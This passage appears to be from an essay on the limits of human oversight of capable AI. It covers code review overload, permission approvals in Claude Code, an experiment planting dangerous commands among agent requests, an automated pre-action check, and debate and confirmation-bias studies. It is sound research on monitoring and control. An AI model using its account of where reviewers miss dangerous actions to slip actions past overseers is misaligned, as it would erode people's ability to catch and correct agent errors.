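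Rest's last two components are harder to teach neutrally. Ruth can't intend to do the right thing, or persist in it, until she or someone else has decided what it is. If she sends her note to the depot manager who needs ten people by Monday, he will probably decide in his own favour. The company could instead send it to a committee that includes staff and someone who speaks for applicants. Before the tool ranks anyone, a public employer could put the standard through the kind of democratic review that Green proposes for government algorithms.

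## Can trained people check AI that is faster or more capable than they are?

Ruth can judge a shortlist if she has time to read it and knows enough about the job. As AI improves, overseers may lose both advantages. A system may produce more work than people can review, or work that a reviewer can't judge however long she spends on it. Hiring more reviewers could solve the first problem, but it wouldn't help with work that none of them could judge.

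A common measure of AI ability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) puts the newer Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

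We can infer little about everyday work from these figures. METR tests models in an idealised setting where nobody interrupts them and mistakes have no consequences. Its hours also measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model works. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI system for programming, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, and by January 2026 only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. METR's figure also doesn't measure how long a person would need to find out which results are wrong when a model succeeds only half of the time.

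### More code than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

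The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer proposed 44 changes in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and by then the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. Total changes had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
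| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment.

These percentages understate how much code went in unread. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, the number of unreviewed changes rose from 11 to about 99. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. To review everything, each reviewer would have had to read roughly three and a half times as many lines as before. A course might help reviewers find more errors in what they read, but it is unlikely to make them read that much faster.

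The company's measures of quality did not get worse. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change went in. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The results therefore don't show that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. They found no sudden drop in quality, but a slow one is still possible. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

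Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made by a person working with AI went through without explicit review. Newcomers who used AI got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than even core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects by AI developers and reports that people typically reviewed AI-written changes 8.1 percentage points less often than other changes. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive contributors may account for most of it.

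### What people do when an agent asks for permission

Claude Code is a coding agent that can run commands and edit files as well as suggest code. By default, it has traditionally asked the user for permission before each action. In Baum and Laux's terms, this makes the user a gate, because no action happens until she approves it.

Many users stop approving each of an AI agent's actions as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching for trouble and interrupting when needed.

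That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the switches work. An agent that never asks for permission runs for longer, so there is more to interrupt. Some interruptions were corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic didn't measure how many mistakes people let through, and it relied on Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions. Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

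Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for permission. 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a practice environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what, refused the command 13.6% of the time. An automated check that judges each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

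| | Number of the 1,053 dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| Stopped by both the person and the automated check | 137 |
| Stopped only by the automated check | 800 |
| Stopped only by the person | 6 |
| Stopped by neither | 110 |

Adding a human approver to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code users in ordinary work refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate too, their sensitivity fell from Z(0.17) − Z(0.03), or about 0.9, to Z(0.05) − Z(0.03), or about 0.2. A sensitivity of 0 would mean they couldn't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

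Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, each tester saw a single bad request among many good ones, which resembles real work in a way that most studies of automation bias don't.

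People who check an AI's work carefully can still miss some of what it does. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code later wouldn't reveal an action that leaves no trace in it, as reading a file of passwords may not. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the result doesn't support the idea that awareness of risk makes people careful.

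### When the reviewer can't judge the answer

Suppose an AI system proposes a new treatment for a rare disease, and the doctors reviewing it can't follow the argument. Giving them more time may not help. AI safety researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and look for methods that let people supervise AI whose work they can't fully check unaided. Xie and Cullen instead see oversight as scaling when education spreads good judgement across society. A country could spread good judgement this way and still have nobody who could evaluate the treatment.

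One proposed method is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. It works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges heard only one side, from a model arguing for an answer that was wrong half of the time. The stronger the model, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became.

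In an invented example, half of each model's answers are right. Judges accept 70% of a weak model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they are correct 65% of the time. A stronger model persuades them to accept 85% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and their accuracy falls to 57.5%.

Later experiments on debate gave mixed results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. Debate helped the judges when that model chose the wrong answer and hurt them when it chose the right one. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that more capable debaters did not make judges less accurate, but they kept the questions equally difficult, and real problems will get harder as AI improves. In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which such a method helped human judges more than simply reading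 a modern model's answer and its reasons.

In an earlier, seemingly more promising study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. But Recchia's group reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

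That strategy works less well as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 25% of those wrong. Her corrections add 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percentage points to the model's score. If a better model gets 5% of them wrong, she adds 1 point.

### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when the reviewer lacks such knowledge. They used questions with two possible answers on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its actual accuracy was 75%.

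In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. The researchers gave everyone a tutorial of about 18 minutes, with advice such as asking for specific facts and testing each possible answer in a separate conversation. Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before they began.

After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Those who read both arguments did no better overall, though they were right more often when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning, but this made no clear difference.

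Each participant got one question that the AI had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Of the 192 participants, 72 still reached the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the AI had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, participants had caught the AI contradicting itself, combined what they learnt from several questions, or both. So probing can work, but it will not reveal errors this way when a model is consistently wrong, and newer models may contradict themselves less often.

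The other experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer alone | 75% |
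| Read the answer, then did research | 74% |
| Read the answer, then did research with GPT-4's list | 73% |
| Did research without any AI (10 people) | 73% |

The lists of suggested questions did not help, and in the first wave of the experiment the people who had them did slightly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to steer a beginner's research usefully. In the later wave, the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer, but the results were still no better than those of GPT-4 alone.

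Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Someone who confirms a few of the many true statements in a long answer may feel that she has confirmed its conclusion. In the study's example, a person could correctly look up the Lojban words for "at the funeral" and learn nothing about the disputed word.

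The ten people who worked without AI had the same average but varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored lower than almost all of those 106. Ten people are too few to show why. Perhaps seeing the answer first pulls both weak and strong reviewers towards the AI's level, which would be another reason to let overseers decide before they see the AI's answer.

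These experiments can't show whether a longer course would have helped. The participants were beginners in the subjects, and neither experiment let them practice on the AI's errors and get feedback, which had reduced mistakes among the students in Berlin. But the results give reason to doubt that a conscientious reviewer with a search engine can check whatever an AI produces.

### Teaching people to choose what to check

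Someone who accepts all of this could still defend training that teaches different skills. Overseers would spend less time learning to check each answer and more time learning to decide which answers deserve attention, read evidence about how a system performs, use other AI tools as reviewers, and recognise work they shouldn't hand over at all.

The case for choosing what to check is partly arithmetic. Nadia reviews code at a payroll company, where AI writes 500 changes a week and 25 contain a serious error. She has time either to read 100 changes carefully and catch 70% of the errors in them, or to skim all 500 and catch 15%.

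| How Nadia spends the week | Errors caught, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Skims all 500 changes | 3.8 |
| Reads 100 carefully, chosen at random | 3.5 |
| Reads the 100 riskiest, which contain 60% of the errors | 10.5 |
| Reads the 100 she thinks riskiest, which contain only 10% of the errors | 1.8 |

A reviewer who knows where errors cluster catches nearly three times as many, but if she is wrong about where they cluster, she catches fewer than she would by choosing which changes to check at random. She therefore also needs to check a few changes at random to find out whether she is looking in the right place.

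She has to know how little she can conclude from a small sample. If she checks *n* random changes and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 60 clean changes, it could still be 5%, which is the actual rate in her case. To show that it is below about 1%, she would need 300 clean changes, assuming she would recognise every error.

People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests to approve individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting. Approving a plan is one decision about the whole task, and the user can compare the written plan with what she wants. Rejecting a plan may only mean that she prefers another approach, so these figures don't show that people catch more errors by reviewing plans.

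More competent users also get better results from agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates, which is encouraging for anyone planning a course because a working grasp of a subject takes far less time to acquire than mastery.

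But the researchers had Claude rate the users' expertise, partly by whether they corrected it and what they asked it to verify, so good supervision was partly built into the definition of expertise. A session can also pass its tests and still contain a security hole. Experts also had more to check, because each of their instructions led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for novices.

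The evidence suggests that whether AI helps people review AI depends on how they use it. The automated check on dangerous commands, which made its own decision about a narrow question, beat the testers by a wide margin. GPT-4's list of things to look up left the judgement to freelancers who knew little about the subject, and it did not help them. A reviewer can also test an automated check by giving it commands she knows to be dangerous, but she can't do that with an AI system that reviews medical arguments no one in the hospital understands.

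The remaining skill is deciding when not to delegate. Even with its own automated check, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. None of these studies trained people to choose what to check or when to refuse and then measured whether they missed fewer errors. A course that taught this would also have to keep people practising the work, because a reviewer who is out of practice will struggle to tell which parts are risky.

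### Making institutions and technology do more of the work

The other response is that no individual training will be enough. The strongest evidence for it is that even skilled reviewers can have too much to review. He and colleagues studied developers, including senior engineers, who knew how to review code but had too much of it. Managers had set a target for the number of changes but none for how well people reviewed them. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for review, decide in advance which changes may go in without a human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

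Organisations can also test whether human approval is an effective check on an AI agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that banks evaluate claims of human control by testing reviewers for habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something familiar. The bank would slip materially wrong proposals among the agent's real ones, block them before they could do harm, and count how many the reviewers caught. It would also record how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. If reviewers approve everything, the agent is in practice acting more independently than the bank's own policy allows. The results could lead a bank to change the reviewers' workload or screen before it blames them.

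Designers can reduce the damage from errors that nobody catches. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for limits on the agent, ways to observe it, or ways to undo its actions. If an agent can only change a copy of the payroll data, Nadia has until payday to notice a mistake. The survey shows what developers want, not whether these features prevent harm. But the answers fit the finding that people are poor at approving actions one at a time, because an action that can be undone needs less approval in advance.

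The evidence is much weaker for technical methods that would let people judge answers beyond their understanding. Debate hasn't yet shown a clear advantage when the judges are human and a modern model chooses its own side. The automated check works on commands whose danger an expert can recognise, so its success doesn't show whether it would work on a disputed medical argument. The company that makes the check also makes the agent it supervises, so someone independent would have to test it before a bank or hospital could rely on it.

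Institutions also need people who can decide which changes nobody will read, plant wrong proposals that resemble real mistakes, and notice when an AI reviewer has stopped finding a certain kind of fault. A company might need only a few such people, but they would need deeper training than a general course provides. Everyone else would still need to understand enough to report that something looks wrong, because the people a system affects, such as families and job applicants, are often the first to see its errors.

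When no one can judge an AI's work, an institution can also limit AI to tasks where something besides a reviewer's opinion can show whether the answer is right. A hospital could accept an AI's reading of a scan if a biopsy will later confirm or refute it, and check the AI's record every month. It could refuse a treatment the AI recommends but its doctors can't evaluate until a clinical trial has tested it. The hospital would then benefit more slowly from AI that is better than its doctors, and the delay might harm patients who would otherwise have recovered.
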